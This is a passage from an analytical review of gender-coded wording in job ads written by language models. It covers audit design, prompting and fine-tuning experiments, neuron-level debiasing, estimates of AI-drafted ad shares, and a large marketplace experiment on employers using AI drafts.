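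| Writer | Mostly male jobs (%) | Mostly female jobs (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.27 |
| Model A: general shift | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.335 | 0.27 |
| Model B: shift by occupation | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.67 |

An audit that pools all its ads, as the Vienna one did, would detect a problem in Model A but not in Model B. An audit that looks only for differences between occupations would find a gap in both models' ads and in human-written ads. To attribute a shift by occupation to a model, an audit has to show that the gap is wider in the model's ads than in people's.

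If readers respond to coded words at all, Model A's ads might make many jobs slightly less appealing to women, while Model B's might steer women away from mostly male jobs and towards mostly female ones, adding to occupational segregation.

Some evidence suggests that language models vary their gendered wording by occupation, but it lacks the figures needed to confirm this. *A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (Stefanowicz-Kocol, 2025) draws on more than 600 job descriptions, totaling about 350,000 words, from fields including science and technology, education, public administration and healthcare. An unnamed "leading large language model" wrote half of them, and the other half came from real online ads. The model often gave agentic qualities, such as leadership and assertiveness, to stereotypically male roles and communal qualities, such as empathy and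 cooperation, to stereotypically female ones.

A model trained on human-written ads would be expected to produce this pattern. It would count as a shift by occupation only if it were stronger in the model-written half of the corpus than in the human-written half, and the abstract gives no figures for either. The choice of jobs is also puzzling, because the abstract describes the professions as gender-neutral but then reports differences between male-dominated and female-linked roles.

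Krebsbach took up the same question in 2024 in *Exploring Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Descriptions*. The published code, which comes without results, calculates the percentages of masculine and feminine words in three files of job descriptions, one each for male-coded, female-coded and gender-neutral jobs. This could reveal a difference between occupations, but without human-written ads it couldn't show whether the model had widened the difference or copied it.

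*Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, a study from Turin, used a much newer model, GPT-5, on a related task that did not involve writing ads. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) collected 114 LinkedIn ads for jobs in Italy, three for each combination of 19 job titles and two levels of experience. In August and September 2025 they pasted the ads into ChatGPT and asked it to describe and draw the ideal candidate. The prompt required it to state a gender, female or male, followed by three adjectives.

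GPT-5 made 81 of the ideal candidates men and 33 women. All the candidates for human resources jobs were women, and all those for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men. It tended to describe women as communicative, empathetic and creative, and men as reliable, disciplined and decisive. In the portraits, 26 of the 33 women smiled, while 59 of the 81 men did not.

Ullasci and colleagues argue that GPT-5 amplifies the biases in its training data. But their main test compares the 71 percent male share with an even split, and the jobs themselves may not be evenly split. If men held 70 percent of such posts, a model whose guesses matched that share would look just as biased. The forced choice also exaggerates any lean toward one gender, because a model that assigns a 60 percent probability to a maintenance technician being a man can answer "male" every time.

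The adjectives are hard to interpret because GPT-5 had to write them after the gender, so *empathetic* may follow from the word "female" as much as from the job. In a second experiment, Ullasci and colleagues specified the gender in 24 invented graduate profiles and submitted each one to GPT-5 three times. GPT-5 used relational and emotional adjectives 27 times for women and 11 times for men, although the job titles it suggested did not differ significantly. The Turin study shows that GPT-5 connects jobs with genders and genders with traits. But an employer who asks for a job ad would not normally mention a gender, so the study does not show whether *empathetic* would appear more often in an ad for a human resources manager than in one for a production supervisor.

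*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) includes a test of a related task, in which a language model wrote career essays about male and female subjects. With a neutral prompt, the model recommended a stereotypically male occupation in 67.5 percent of the essays about each sex, and stereotypically female occupations hardly appeared. With a prompt designed to bring out bias, 93.5 percent of the essays about women recommended a stereotypically female occupation. If ad writing works in a similar way, an audit with a single prompt could find a general shift towards male stereotypes but miss differences in how the model treats women and men, or the reverse.

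### An audit that would settle both questions

A decisive audit would compare a model's ad with a person's ad for the same job. Researchers could start with real ads from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made it easy to draft ads with a model. They would choose occupations ranging from almost all men to almost all women, and reduce each ad to the job's title, duties, pay, location and required qualifications. Each model would then write an ad from those facts.

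The fact sheet could itself affect the wording of the ads, because it leaves out things that the original employer knew. To check, the researchers could pay experienced recruiters to write ads from some of the same sheets without AI. If the recruiters' ads differed from the originals in the same way as the model's, the sheet would be the cause of the difference.

The prompts should resemble what employers type. One version might contain only the job title and another the whole fact sheet, and neither should mention bias or inclusion. Because a model's output varies, researchers should run each prompt several times and average the results for each job, so that near-copies don't count as separate evidence. They should also record the date and the exact version of every model. They could match half of the drafts to the length of the human-written ad and set no limit for the rest, which would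 separate the effect of length from that of word choice.

The researchers would need to choose the word lists and any exclusions before seeing any drafts. Doing so would have settled in advance how to treat the heading "Responsibilities:" in both human-written and model-written ads. People who don't know who wrote each ad should then mark whether each coded word describes the applicant, the work or the company, so that "analytical mind" and "competitor research" are counted separately. A second word list would show whether the result depends on the first, and a panel of readers could rate how masculine a sample of the ads sounds.

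For each job, the result would be an amount and not a label. The researchers would subtract the feminine score from the masculine score to get a net score, and then subtract the human-written ad's net score from the model's. Plotting these differences against the share of men in each occupation and fitting a straight line answers both questions:

difference in net score = general shift + slope × (share of men − average share of men)

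The general shift is the height of the line at an average occupation, and the slope is the shift by occupation. Suppose the general shift is 0.4 percentage points, the slope is 0.6, and the average occupation is half male. In an occupation that is 90 percent male, the model's ads would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 points more masculine than the human-written ones, or 1.6 words in a 250-word ad. In an occupation that is 10 percent male, the difference would be 0.16 points, or less than half a word.

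Such an audit would need about 500 matched pairs of ads to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a general shift of a quarter of a masculine-coded word per ad. This assumes that 250-word ads contain about two such words on average, and that two ads for the same job often differ by a word or two through chance alone. Detecting a difference of the same size between mostly male and mostly female jobs would take about 1,000 pairs in each group. The Vienna audit had enough ads to detect a general shift, and matching them by job would have improved it far more than adding others. The human-written ads and fact sheets could be reused, so testing each new model would require only new drafts.

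## Prompting and fine-tuning models to write neutral ads

Yanni found that GPT-4's drafts lean masculine, and asking a model for neutral ones may not fix this. When Borchers and colleagues tried it with GPT-3 in 2022, it made almost no difference. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better, at least by their own score. Today's models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, but researchers have mostly tested them on text other than job ads.

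### The GPT-3 experiment

To choose which jobs to study, Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the worker's gender 1,000 times per job. They kept 15 jobs: five whose workers GPT-3 almost always called male (such as plumber and software developer), five whose workers it almost always called female (such as nurse and secretary) and five with an even mix (such as administrator and writer). In January 2022 they collected 1,275 ads from a UK job site, 85 for each job. GPT-3 then wrote 5,400 ads from nine plain prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a {job}", and almost as many from nine prompts that asked for an unbiased ad or mentioned diversity.

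They also fine-tuned GPT-3 in three separate runs. One run used 1,163 of the real ads. Another used only the least biased tenth of the ads for each job (127 ads), and the last used the most biased tenth (125 ads).

Their bias score adds up matches from four word lists:

bias score = (masculine-coded words + superlatives + gender-laden words + intense words) ÷ (4 × all words)

The masculine-coded words come from the 2011 list. The intense words are those people rate as very pleasant, exciting or dominant. Borchers and colleagues started with six measures and kept the ones that tended to rise and fall together in real ads. They left out feminine-coded words because the results for those were hard to interpret.

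The ads were also meant to be realistic, so three people read 30 ads from each method and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

| Ads | Number | Change in bias score from plain GPT-3 (%) | Judged human-written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, plain prompts | 5,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Real ads | 1,275 | −15.4 | 100 |
| GPT-3, diversity prompts | 5,397 | −1.3 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on all real ads | 600 | −17.1 | 95 |
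| Fine-tuned on the least biased ads | 600 | −41.8 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned on the most biased ads | 596 | +9.0 | 90 |

Asking outright for an unbiased ad did not help. The plain prompts had average scores between 0.057 and 0.061. A request for an ad without any gender bias scored 0.063, the worst of all 18 prompts, and "Compose an unbiased job ad for a {job}" scored 0.062. The only prompt that lowered the score by much was "We are focused on hiring minority groups, write a job ad for a {job}", which scored 0.046. The other eight prompts meant to reduce bias averaged slightly higher than the plain prompts.

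GPT-3 sometimes repeated the instruction instead of following it. One ad for an engineer ended with "This is a gender neutral job ad." An ad for an artist, written from the minority groups prompt, included the line "If you are an artist of color, please apply!" The ads from plain prompts averaged only 82 words, so a sentence or two about hiring policy could noticeably lower the score without changing how the ad describes the applicant.

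### Why the choice of examples mattered

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's probabilities so that its output resembles the examples it is trained on. After GPT-3 was trained on all the real ads, its ads scored about the same as real ones. Training on more ads of the same kind would presumably have made it better at writing typical ads, but not at writing more neutral ones.

The two smaller sets had only about eight ads per job. Even with so few, the model trained on the least biased ads scored 30 percent lower than the model trained on all the ads, and the model trained on the most biased ads scored 31 percent higher. Both smaller sets covered the same jobs and were almost the same size, so the difference must come from which ads they contained.

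It is less clear what the model learned from the least biased ads. Plain GPT-3's average score of 0.059 equals about 24 matches per 100 words across the four lists, with some words counted more than once. In the Canadian ads that Gaucher and colleagues scored, fewer than one word in 100 was masculine-coded. If GPT-3 used such words about as often, deleting all of them would have lowered its score by only about 4 percent. In that case, most of the 41.8 percent drop must have come from the other three lists. The least biased ads may have been plainer, with fewer superlatives and less enthusiasm.

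The test was also partly circular, as Borchers and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same score to choose the training ads and to judge the results. I think it is good evidence that a model can pick up a style from 127 examples, but weak evidence that readers would find the style more neutral.

The fine-tuned ads averaged 260 words and included details such as salaries and required experience, which made them look real. But the judges did not check whether an ad matched its prompt. A prompt for a plumber produced an ad for a locum staff nurse in Exeter, and an ad for an engineer asked for someone "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values".

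### Prompting newer models

The failure of the diversity prompts probably tells us little about current models, which rarely respond to a request for a job ad by repeating the request. The result about examples is more likely to apply to current models, and it could matter even to employers who don't fine-tune them. An employer who pastes in last year's ad and asks for a similar one will probably get last year's wording as well as its layout.

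No published study appears to have compared the ads a current model writes for the same set of jobs when given a plain prompt, a request for neutral wording, a word list, or a second pass. Existing tests each cover part of this comparison.

The GPT-4 ads in an audit by Develop Diverse (2024) scored worse than human-written ones even though the company had asked for inclusive ads. The company didn't report any GPT-4 ads written without that request, so it's unclear how much the request helped, if at all. Develop Diverse's later article, *Inclusive job ads*, reports "consistent and concerning" results from hundreds of ads, including rewrites by language models.

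*Unboxing Occupational Bias* (2024), a study of how models associate people with occupations, describes two ways to make a model correct itself. The user can ask it to identify possible stereotypes before it answers, or let it answer and then tell it to remove any bias. The study used the first method on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but not to write job ads. An employer using the second method would draft the ad as usual and then ask the model for a neutral version.

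The closest thing to a test of supplying a word list is in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026). The researchers needed neutral sentences for another experiment, so they gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, a list of swaps such as *salesman* to *salesperson* and told it to replace stereotyped adjectives as well. They tried several prompts on 100 hand-checked sentences, and the best prompt was right 96 percent of the time. Most of its errors were small cases of neutralising too much.

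This result suggests that a current model would have little trouble avoiding a list of forbidden words in a job ad. But choosing the substitutes is hard. One of the prompt's own examples changes a "daring boy" to an "adventurous child", and *adventurous* is masculine-coded on the 2011 list.

Debiasing prompts may also make the writing slightly worse. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate the coherence of more than 3,100 responses to questions about people in various occupations, on a scale from 1 to 5, and repeated this for five runs. The two most effective prompting methods lowered the scores slightly, by no more than half a point. The researchers consider this insignificant, but half a point is an eighth of the scale, so an employer might notice a drop of that size.

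### A rewrite and its scores

People wrote the best-documented rewrite of a real ad. In *A fair hiring hack*, Kang and He describe how they revised an ad for an entry-level job at a large Canadian investment firm. They replaced masculine-coded words with neutral synonyms, and the firm's human resources team checked that the content stayed the same.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about results | "drive results" | "motivation to achieve results" |
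| Wording about finance | "passion for capital markets" | "interest in capital markets" |
| Masculine-coded words (%) | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| Feminine-coded words (%) | 0.61 | 0.89 |

In a 250-word ad, that would mean one or two masculine-coded words instead of about four, and about two feminine-coded words instead of one or two.

The rewritten ad has more feminine-coded than masculine-coded words, so a tool that compares the two counts would change its label from masculine-coded to feminine-coded. However, when Kang and He showed one version or the other to 790 people, those who read the rewrite thought the ideal candidate was less masculine but no more feminine. An employer who kept editing until the tool labeled the ad neutral would have been fixing a problem that readers didn't notice.

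Kang and He also treated *entrepreneurial* and both of the original phrases in the table as masculine-coded, although the published word list didn't include them. A model told only to avoid the listed words could have left all three in the ad.

### Neuron-level control

You et al. changed the model's internal computations as well as its instructions. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with thousands of neurons. Each neuron is a number, called an activation, that the model recalculates for every token. If some neurons are active mainly when the text is about a man, switching them off might make masculine wording less likely.

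To find such neurons, You and colleagues ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For each neuron and each type of sentence, they calculated an effect size. For neutral sentences it is:

effect size = (average activation on neutral sentences − average activation on all other sentences) ÷ typical spread of the activations

The default cut-off for effect size was 0.5, which a neuron reaches if it averages 0.9 on neutral sentences and 0.4 on the rest, with a spread of 1. The method combined effect size with how often the neuron was active and the relative difference between the averages. A neuron counted as neutral only if it scored highest for neutral sentences and passed the cut-offs. Most of the gender neurons in Qwen 2.5 were in the first six layers, while those in Llama 3.1 were more spread out.

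They then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a masculine, feminine or neutral form, both with and without the neurons for the other two forms switched off. Two human raters judged 200 rewrites from each condition. Averaged over the raters, the share of rewrites in the requested form rose from about 86 percent to about 97 percent when the neurons were switched off. However, one rater judged that the share that kept their meaning fell from 93 percent to 86 percent.

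The method did worst at producing neutral wording, which is what an employer would want from it. You et al. tested two models on two datasets. Switching off the masculine and feminine neurons increased the share of neutral terms in only one of the four model and dataset pairs, by 0.22 percentage points. In the other three, the share fell or stayed the same.

They did not test the method on job ads. Their sentences averaged between 12 and 20 tokens. Their automatic score counted words such as *he*, *chairwoman* and *they*, but ignored adjectives such as *competitive*. It counted *leader* as a neutral term, although the 2011 list codes words beginning with *lead-* as masculine. An ad for a dominant, competitive leader could therefore pass as neutral. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which people who use ChatGPT don't have.

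### Lost requirements and vague wording

A rewrite can improve an ad's score and still make the ad worse, most seriously by changing the job itself. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) trained a model to rewrite job descriptions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. In its examples, relatively small edits improved the scores. But some rewrites changed "cells and molecules" to "databases and documents", "NVIDIA" to "MIT" and "Princeton" to "Paris". One turned "wont" into "would", which reverses the meaning of a sentence. The researchers thought such errors were fairly rare among their 400 test ads, but they didn't count them.

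A recruiter who checks only for gendered language may miss these mistakes because the text can still read well. A biologist will then skip an ad that now describes database work.

Older methods make errors that are easier to spot. Ghilain (2025), in *Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads*, used a program that altered each word's embedding to reduce its lean towards either gender, then replaced strongly gendered words with the nearest match. In one ad, the program changed "great time management skills" to "amazing time work managing required" and introduced a mention of an "architectural lawyer".

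Ghilain compared 100 rewrites with the originals by hand and judged 14 perfect, 30 good, 26 acceptable but imprecise, 18 missing part of the original meaning and 12 poor. The program replaced words regardless of the surrounding sentence, so a current language model would almost certainly do better.

Vagueness is likely to remain a problem even with good models, because the most neutral word is often less specific. "Interest in capital markets" is arguably a slightly weaker requirement than "passion for capital markets". If a model changes "lead a team of four" to "work with a team of four", the reader no longer knows that the job involves managing people.

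### Swapped words, diversity statements and feminine coding

Other rewrites improve the score without making the ad more neutral. A model told to avoid *competitive* might ask for someone "who loves to outperform colleagues", which removes the listed word but still describes the same kind of person.

A score that accounts for context might catch this. In *Probing Social Bias in Labor Market Text Generation by ChatGPT*, Ding, Hu and colleagues hide each word of an ad in turn and have a language model predict the missing word. If masculine-coded words fit the gaps better than feminine-coded ones, the ad scores as masculine, even if it contains no masculine-coded words. On a sample of job ads, the scores closely matched the judgments of six experts, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Ding and colleagues did not test the score on rewritten ads, but it would be a more demanding check than counting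 the words the model was told to avoid. A second word-list tool would help less, because the four German tools that Mihaljević and colleagues compared often disagreed about the same ad.

A model can also add promises that the employer never made. When a prompt mentions inclusion, the model can easily add "We are committed to diversity", which is untrue if the employer has no diversity policy. Because *committed* is a feminine-coded word, adding the line can change an ad's rating from masculine-coded to neutral in a count of coded words, even though every masculine-coded word is still there.

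Mentioning a gender in the prompt can change what a model writes about. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023), in *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, asked ChatGPT for articles on why people should become professors. ChatGPT wrote about intellectual freedom, the joy of teaching and job security when the prompt mentioned no gender. When the prompt mentioned women or men, it left those attractions out and wrote mostly about gender equality. It even wrote that more male professors would make universities more inclusive. Newer models may handle this better, but an employer who asks for an ad that appeals to women should check that the draft still describes the job.

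When prompted in German, ChatGPT used gender-fair forms only if the prompt did, and it sometimes got them wrong, producing the nonexistent word "Experte:r" for "expert".

Some methods can also push an ad too far towards feminine coding. The score that Borchers and colleagues used can't detect this, because it doesn't count feminine-coded words. Hu and colleagues added such words to ads. They argued that some masculine-coded traits have no neutral synonym, so a writer should keep them and balance them with feminine-coded ones. Their algorithm calculated how many words of each kind an ad should have, and across 100,000 ads it reduced the average size of the bias score from 0.41 to 0.06.

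That drop was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm chose the word counts to bring the same score to zero. It also didn't write any ads, because Hu and colleagues had no good way to turn the counts back into text in 2022. A current language model could probably do it. The weights are a bigger problem. Hu and colleagues sorted the words on each list into strong and weak ones, and in their formula one weak feminine-coded word cancels out about 20 weak masculine-coded ones. A model could therefore bring an aggressive ad's score to zero by adding a word or two about support and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

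Kang and He advise against replacing masculine-coded words with feminine-coded ones because they worry this could provoke a backlash against women who don't present themselves as feminine.

None of these tests of models measured who applied. Borchers and colleagues note that the gender balance of applicants might measure bias more accurately than word counts, and that they can't tell whether their less biased ads would attract a more diverse group. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports on research in which changing the wording made very little difference to who showed interest.

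## How many ads AI drafts, and what happens when employers get a draft

A masculine-coded draft can affect applicants only if an employer publishes it. Language models wrote or heavily rewrote an estimated 3 to 4 percent of LinkedIn job ads in October 2023. The share is almost certainly higher now, but surveys of employers don't show by how much. The best evidence on what employers do with a draft comes from an experiment in which an online job marketplace offered drafts to about half of its new employers, chosen at random. About three-quarters of those offered a draft took it, and most of those who did published it unedited.

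### A count of LinkedIn ads

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 304.3 million LinkedIn job ads, along with press releases and consumer complaints. It estimated the share of model-written text in the whole collection from words that models use much more often than people do. It did not try to identify which ads a model had written, which is hard to do for a single short text.

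The method starts from two sets of examples: text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and similar text that a model wrote. For each word, the researchers measure how often it occurs in each set. They then treat new ads as a mixture of the two:

frequency in new ads = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in model text

α is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. Suppose a word occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of model sentences. If it occurs in 1.4 percent of sentences in new ads, α is 4 percent, because 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 11 = 1.4. An estimate from one word would be very unreliable, so the method uses many words and finds the α that fits them best.

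Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made from older ads and model-written ones. For administrative jobs, it estimated that 11.6 percent of the ads were model-written when the true share was 10 percent, and 1.2 percent when there were none. The estimates for engineering jobs were about one percentage point too high.

| Employers | Estimated AI-written share, October 2023 (%) |
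|---|---|
| All | 3–4 |
| Small firms | 5–10 |
| Small firms founded before 1980 | 4.0 |
| Small firms founded 1980–2000 | 7.2 |
| Small firms founded 2000–2015 | 10.2 |
| Small firms founded after 2015 | 14.1 |

Small firms here are those that posted no more than two ads a year. Their range reflects differences between kinds of job, with engineering and sales close to 10 percent. Among the youngest small firms, the figure reached about 15 percent for some kinds of job.

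The figure for all employers is low partly because large firms post most of the ads. Liang and colleagues suggest that these firms can afford to have staff write their ads and often advertise the same job several times a year, so they need less new text.

An error of one or two points is large relative to the overall figure, though small relative to the figure for the youngest firms. If the method overestimated the share in the full collection by as much as it did in the tests, the true share was closer to 2 or 3 percent. The rise since ChatGPT's release is still statistically significant, because the same method gave lower estimates for earlier ads.

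Liang and colleagues also sometimes describe their results as a share of ads and sometimes as a share of sentences, and the two could differ widely. If employers who used a model let it write half of each ad, and 4 percent of all sentences were model-written, then 8 percent of ads would contain model-written text.

### Why the count is out of date

The LinkedIn data end in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Use peaked in July and had levelled off by October. Liang and colleagues suggest that most of the firms that wanted to use a model may already have been doing so, or that model-written text may have become harder to detect.

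Their other data cover a later period but don't show whether AI use has levelled off. The estimated share for consumer complaints rose from 15.3 percent in August 2023 to 17.7 percent a year later. On Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, it stayed at about 24 percent from December 2023 to September 2024. Use could have levelled off, or it could still be growing while the models write more like people and become harder to detect.

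The main analysis used examples of model-written text from GPT-3.5, and a newer model may tend to use different words. When Liang and colleagues repeated the press release analysis with examples from an August 2024 version of GPT-4, the estimates rose slightly. The method also misses drafts that people have heavily edited. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. That seems right for later years, but the overall LinkedIn figure is small enough that false positives could make it too high.

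### Surveys of employers

Surveys are more recent and give much higher figures. In June 2026, 40 percent of U.S. employers surveyed for the job site ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026) said they used AI to write job descriptions. The respondents were more than 1,000 recruiters and hiring managers from an online panel. A third of them worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees, so the sample represents large companies far better than it does typical employers.

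SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, gives a figure of 66 percent that is easy to misread. In February 2025 it surveyed 2,040 HR professionals. It reports that 43 percent of organizations used AI in HR, 51 percent used it in recruiting and 66 percent used it to write job descriptions. Recruiting is part of HR, so the second figure can't be larger than the first unless it has a different base. The likeliest reading is that each percentage applies only to the group before it:

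0.43 × 0.51 × 0.66 = 0.14

On that reading, about 14 percent of organizations used AI to write job descriptions. SHRM's next survey, in December 2025, supports that reading because it found that 27 percent of all organizations used AI in recruiting, which is a plausible rise from 22 percent (0.43 × 0.51) but would be a steep fall from 51 percent. If two-thirds of that 27 percent used AI for job descriptions, the share of all organizations would be 18 percent.

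German surveys differ even more. DGFP (2025), a study by an association of HR managers, found that 90 percent of respondents used AI tools when creating job ads. IAB (2026), a study by the research institute of Germany's employment agency, found that only about 25 percent of German workplaces used generative AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2023. Both figures can be right only if the DGFP's respondents are very unusual employers. The staffing company Randstad (2025) reports that 70 percent of firms that use AI in recruiting use it to write job ads. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, found that just 18 percent of firms regularly use AI in HR work. Together, the two results suggest that at most 13 percent of all firms use AI to write job ads, if the samples are comparable.

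The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used some kind of AI in June 2026, up from about 12 percent in autumn 2023. The share that use it for job ads must be lower, since many businesses will use AI only for other things. But the increase in overall use is a good reason to think that the LinkedIn figures from 2023 are now much too low.

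### Why a share of employers is not a share of ads

Even a perfect survey of employers would not show how many ads AI drafts, because some employers post far more ads than others. For example, 40 out of 100 employers might use AI to write ads. If those 40 are small firms that each post two ads a year and draft one of them with AI, and the other 60 employers post 20 ads each, AI drafts 40 of the 1,280 ads, or about 3 percent.

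Now suppose the 40 firms that use AI are the large ones. They post 20 ads each and use AI for all of them, while the other 60 firms post two each. AI then drafts 800 of the 920 ads, or 87 percent. The survey result would be 40 percent in both cases.

It isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found the most model-written text in ads from small, young firms, which would make the share of ads drafted with AI lower than the share of employers using it. But in SHRM's December 2025 survey, 60 percent of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. Large organizations may have caught up since 2023, or they may mainly use AI for other HR tasks, such as screening résumés.

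The answers also depend on what people count as using AI to write a job ad. A recruiter who once asked ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph can truthfully say yes, and so can one who publishes whole AI drafts. The difference matters for gendered wording because the first recruiter chose nearly all of the words herself.

### An experiment with 180,000 employers

Wiles and Horton avoided these problems by working with an online marketplace that could record what each employer did with a draft. Businesses hire people there for remote work such as programming, copy editing and graphic design, and many of the jobs are short. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), the latest version of the paper, revises some of the results.

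Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, the site randomly divided about 180,000 newly registered employers into two groups as they began to post their first job. Employers in the control group wrote their own ads as usual. Employers in the other group could choose between "get started using AI" and "I'll do it without AI". Those who chose AI described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, wrote the ad. Its instructions called for about 100 words and a bulleted list of skills, and didn't mention tone, inclusion or gender.

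One employer asked for someone to make an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The draft repeated this request and then listed what the ideal candidate should have, including research skills, attention to detail and time management, none of which the employer had mentioned. No word in this draft is on the 2011 list of gendered words, but the example shows how a model can turn a request for a task into a description of a person.

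### How much employers edited

About 75 percent of employers who were offered an AI draft took one. The page had instructions to review the ad and make it their own, and buttons for changes such as "Make it casual" and "Add more details". Hardly anyone used the buttons, and the most popular, "Make it casual", was used for only 3.3 percent of ads.

To measure editing, Wiles and Horton compared each published ad with the model's draft using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

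similarity = 2 × (elements in both texts) ÷ (elements in the draft + elements in the published ad)

Among employers who took a draft, the similarity score between the draft and the ad averaged 0.89, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If the elements compared are words, a 100-word draft and a 100-word ad would get this score if they shared 89 words.

The site also generated a hidden draft for each control-group ad, using details such as the job title and required skills. These drafts had an average similarity of about 0.3 to the ads employers wrote themselves, so two ads for the same job have a good deal in common even when written independently. The jump from 0.3 to 0.89 is strong evidence that employers kept most of the model's text.

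The exact amount is less certain. Wiles and Horton report an overall average of 0.65 for the group, but it would be 0.74 if three-quarters of ads averaged 0.89 and the rest 0.3. Still, the main finding holds in the latest version. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, most employers who used AI accepted the draft without edits.

Most coded words in these employers' drafts would therefore have reached job seekers. A corporate recruiter might edit more, since she may have a house style, a legal department and a previous ad for the same job. The employers in the experiment were new to the site, and only a quarter of those in the control group finished their ad.

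### More ads but no more hires

Offering employers a draft made them 19 percent more likely to post a job and cut their writing time by 44 percent, according to the latest version of the paper. But the number of hires did not rise, because each ad was 15 percent less likely to lead to one. The 2024 version gave these three figures as 20, 40 and 18 percent.

The detailed figures in the 2024 draft show how more ads could produce no more hires:

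| Per 1,000 employers | No draft offered | Draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Ads published | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Employers who hired someone | 48 | 48 |

Job seekers sent almost 1,200 more applications per 1,000 employers but got no more jobs. In the latest version of their paper, Wiles and Horton estimate that the time job seekers wasted was worth six times as much as the time employers saved.

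One of the two main reasons they give is that easy drafting attracted employers who weren't very interested in hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some simply wanted to see who was available. Employers in the group with AI access also interviewed about 16 percent fewer applicants per ad.

The other reason is that the ads became more generic. Wiles and Horton turned each ad into an embedding and calculated its average cosine similarity to all the other ads. The average rose from 0.753 to 0.767. Job ads are all fairly similar, so the scores ran only from about 0.67 to 0.81, and the rise covers a tenth of that range. The ads also became more alike in length. Short ads got longer and very long ones got shorter, so the median rose from 56 words to 88 while the average stayed at about 100.

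It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. Wiles and Horton conclude in the 2024 abstract that drafts must have reduced hiring even for jobs that employers would have posted anyway. That doesn't follow from the totals alone. If none of the 56 extra ads in the table led to a hire, the other 248 could have produced 48 hires, the same number as without drafts. They acknowledge this possibility later in the paper. The fall in hiring per ad is therefore not good evidence that the drafts' wording put suitable people off.

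Ads received about 5 percent more applications on average in the 2024 draft, but nearly all of the increase went to employers registered outside the main English-speaking countries, whose ads gained about 1.8 applications each on a base of 14.7. Many of these employers probably write English as a second language, so GPT-3.5 would have improved their ads the most. This is a better indication that job seekers respond to how an ad is written, although some may have been responding to its length.

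Before AI, employers who spent more time on an ad usually wrote a longer one, and longer ads attracted more applicants, presumably because the effort suggested a serious employer. With AI, an employer could get a full-length ad in a few minutes, and the ads that took the least time attracted more applicants.

Generic drafting may also affect gendered wording. In MIT Sloan's example, a model writes an ad for an experienced "go-getter" with a background in software engineering, when the employer might have specified four years of experience with Python and Julia. Describing a personality instead of listing specific qualifications leaves more room for gender-coded words. *Go-getter* sounds agentic, though it isn't on the 2011 list. If many employers publish similar descriptions, any gendered slant in the wording could affect many applicant pools at once.

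### The untested gender question

The 2024 draft doesn't report the applicants' sex or any score for gendered wording, and the abstract of the latest version mentions neither. The one large experiment on AI-drafted job ads therefore leaves the gender question untested. The extra applications could have come mostly from men, mostly from women or equally from both.

The experiment did produce much of the data needed to answer this. Each of the roughly 22,500 ads in the control group has both the employer's own text and a hidden model-written draft for the same job. Scoring both would show whether GPT-3.5 used more masculine-coded words than the employers did. The ads are short and would contain few coded words, but 22,500 pairs should be more than enough, since about 500 would be enough to detect a general shift in an audit of 250-word ads.

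If researchers knew the applicants' sex, or estimated it from first names, they could compare the female share of applicants between the two groups of employers. The experiment covered 50,125 ads and about 845,000 applications. If the female share typically varies by 25 percentage points from one ad to another, this sample is large enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 points between the groups. Researchers could therefore easily detect a drop of 1.2 points, as in the hypothetical example at the start.

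Such a comparison would measure the effect of offering a draft, not of gendered wording alone. Drafts also changed the length and specificity of the ads, and they brought in employers who would otherwise not have posted a job. If the extra ads were mostly for programmers, the female share of applicants could fall even if the wording had no effect on women. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing ads for the same kind of work. To isolate the effect of wording, the site would have to randomly assign employers to receive either ordinary drafts or gender-neutral ones.

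## Laboratory experiments on readers of job ads

Offering employers an AI draft changes an ad's length, content and wording at once. To test the wording by itself, psychologists write two versions of an ad for the same job and compare how readers rate them. Women usually find the job slightly less appealing when the ad is full of masculine-coded words than when it is full of feminine-coded ones. But the test ads contained far more coded words than real ads do, most readers were students who weren't applying for jobs, and a later replication found the effect for only one kind of employer.

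The best-known experiments are in the 2011 paper by Gaucher and colleagues. Two of its five studies count words in real ads, and the other three are experiments on readers.

### Two theories and the word counts
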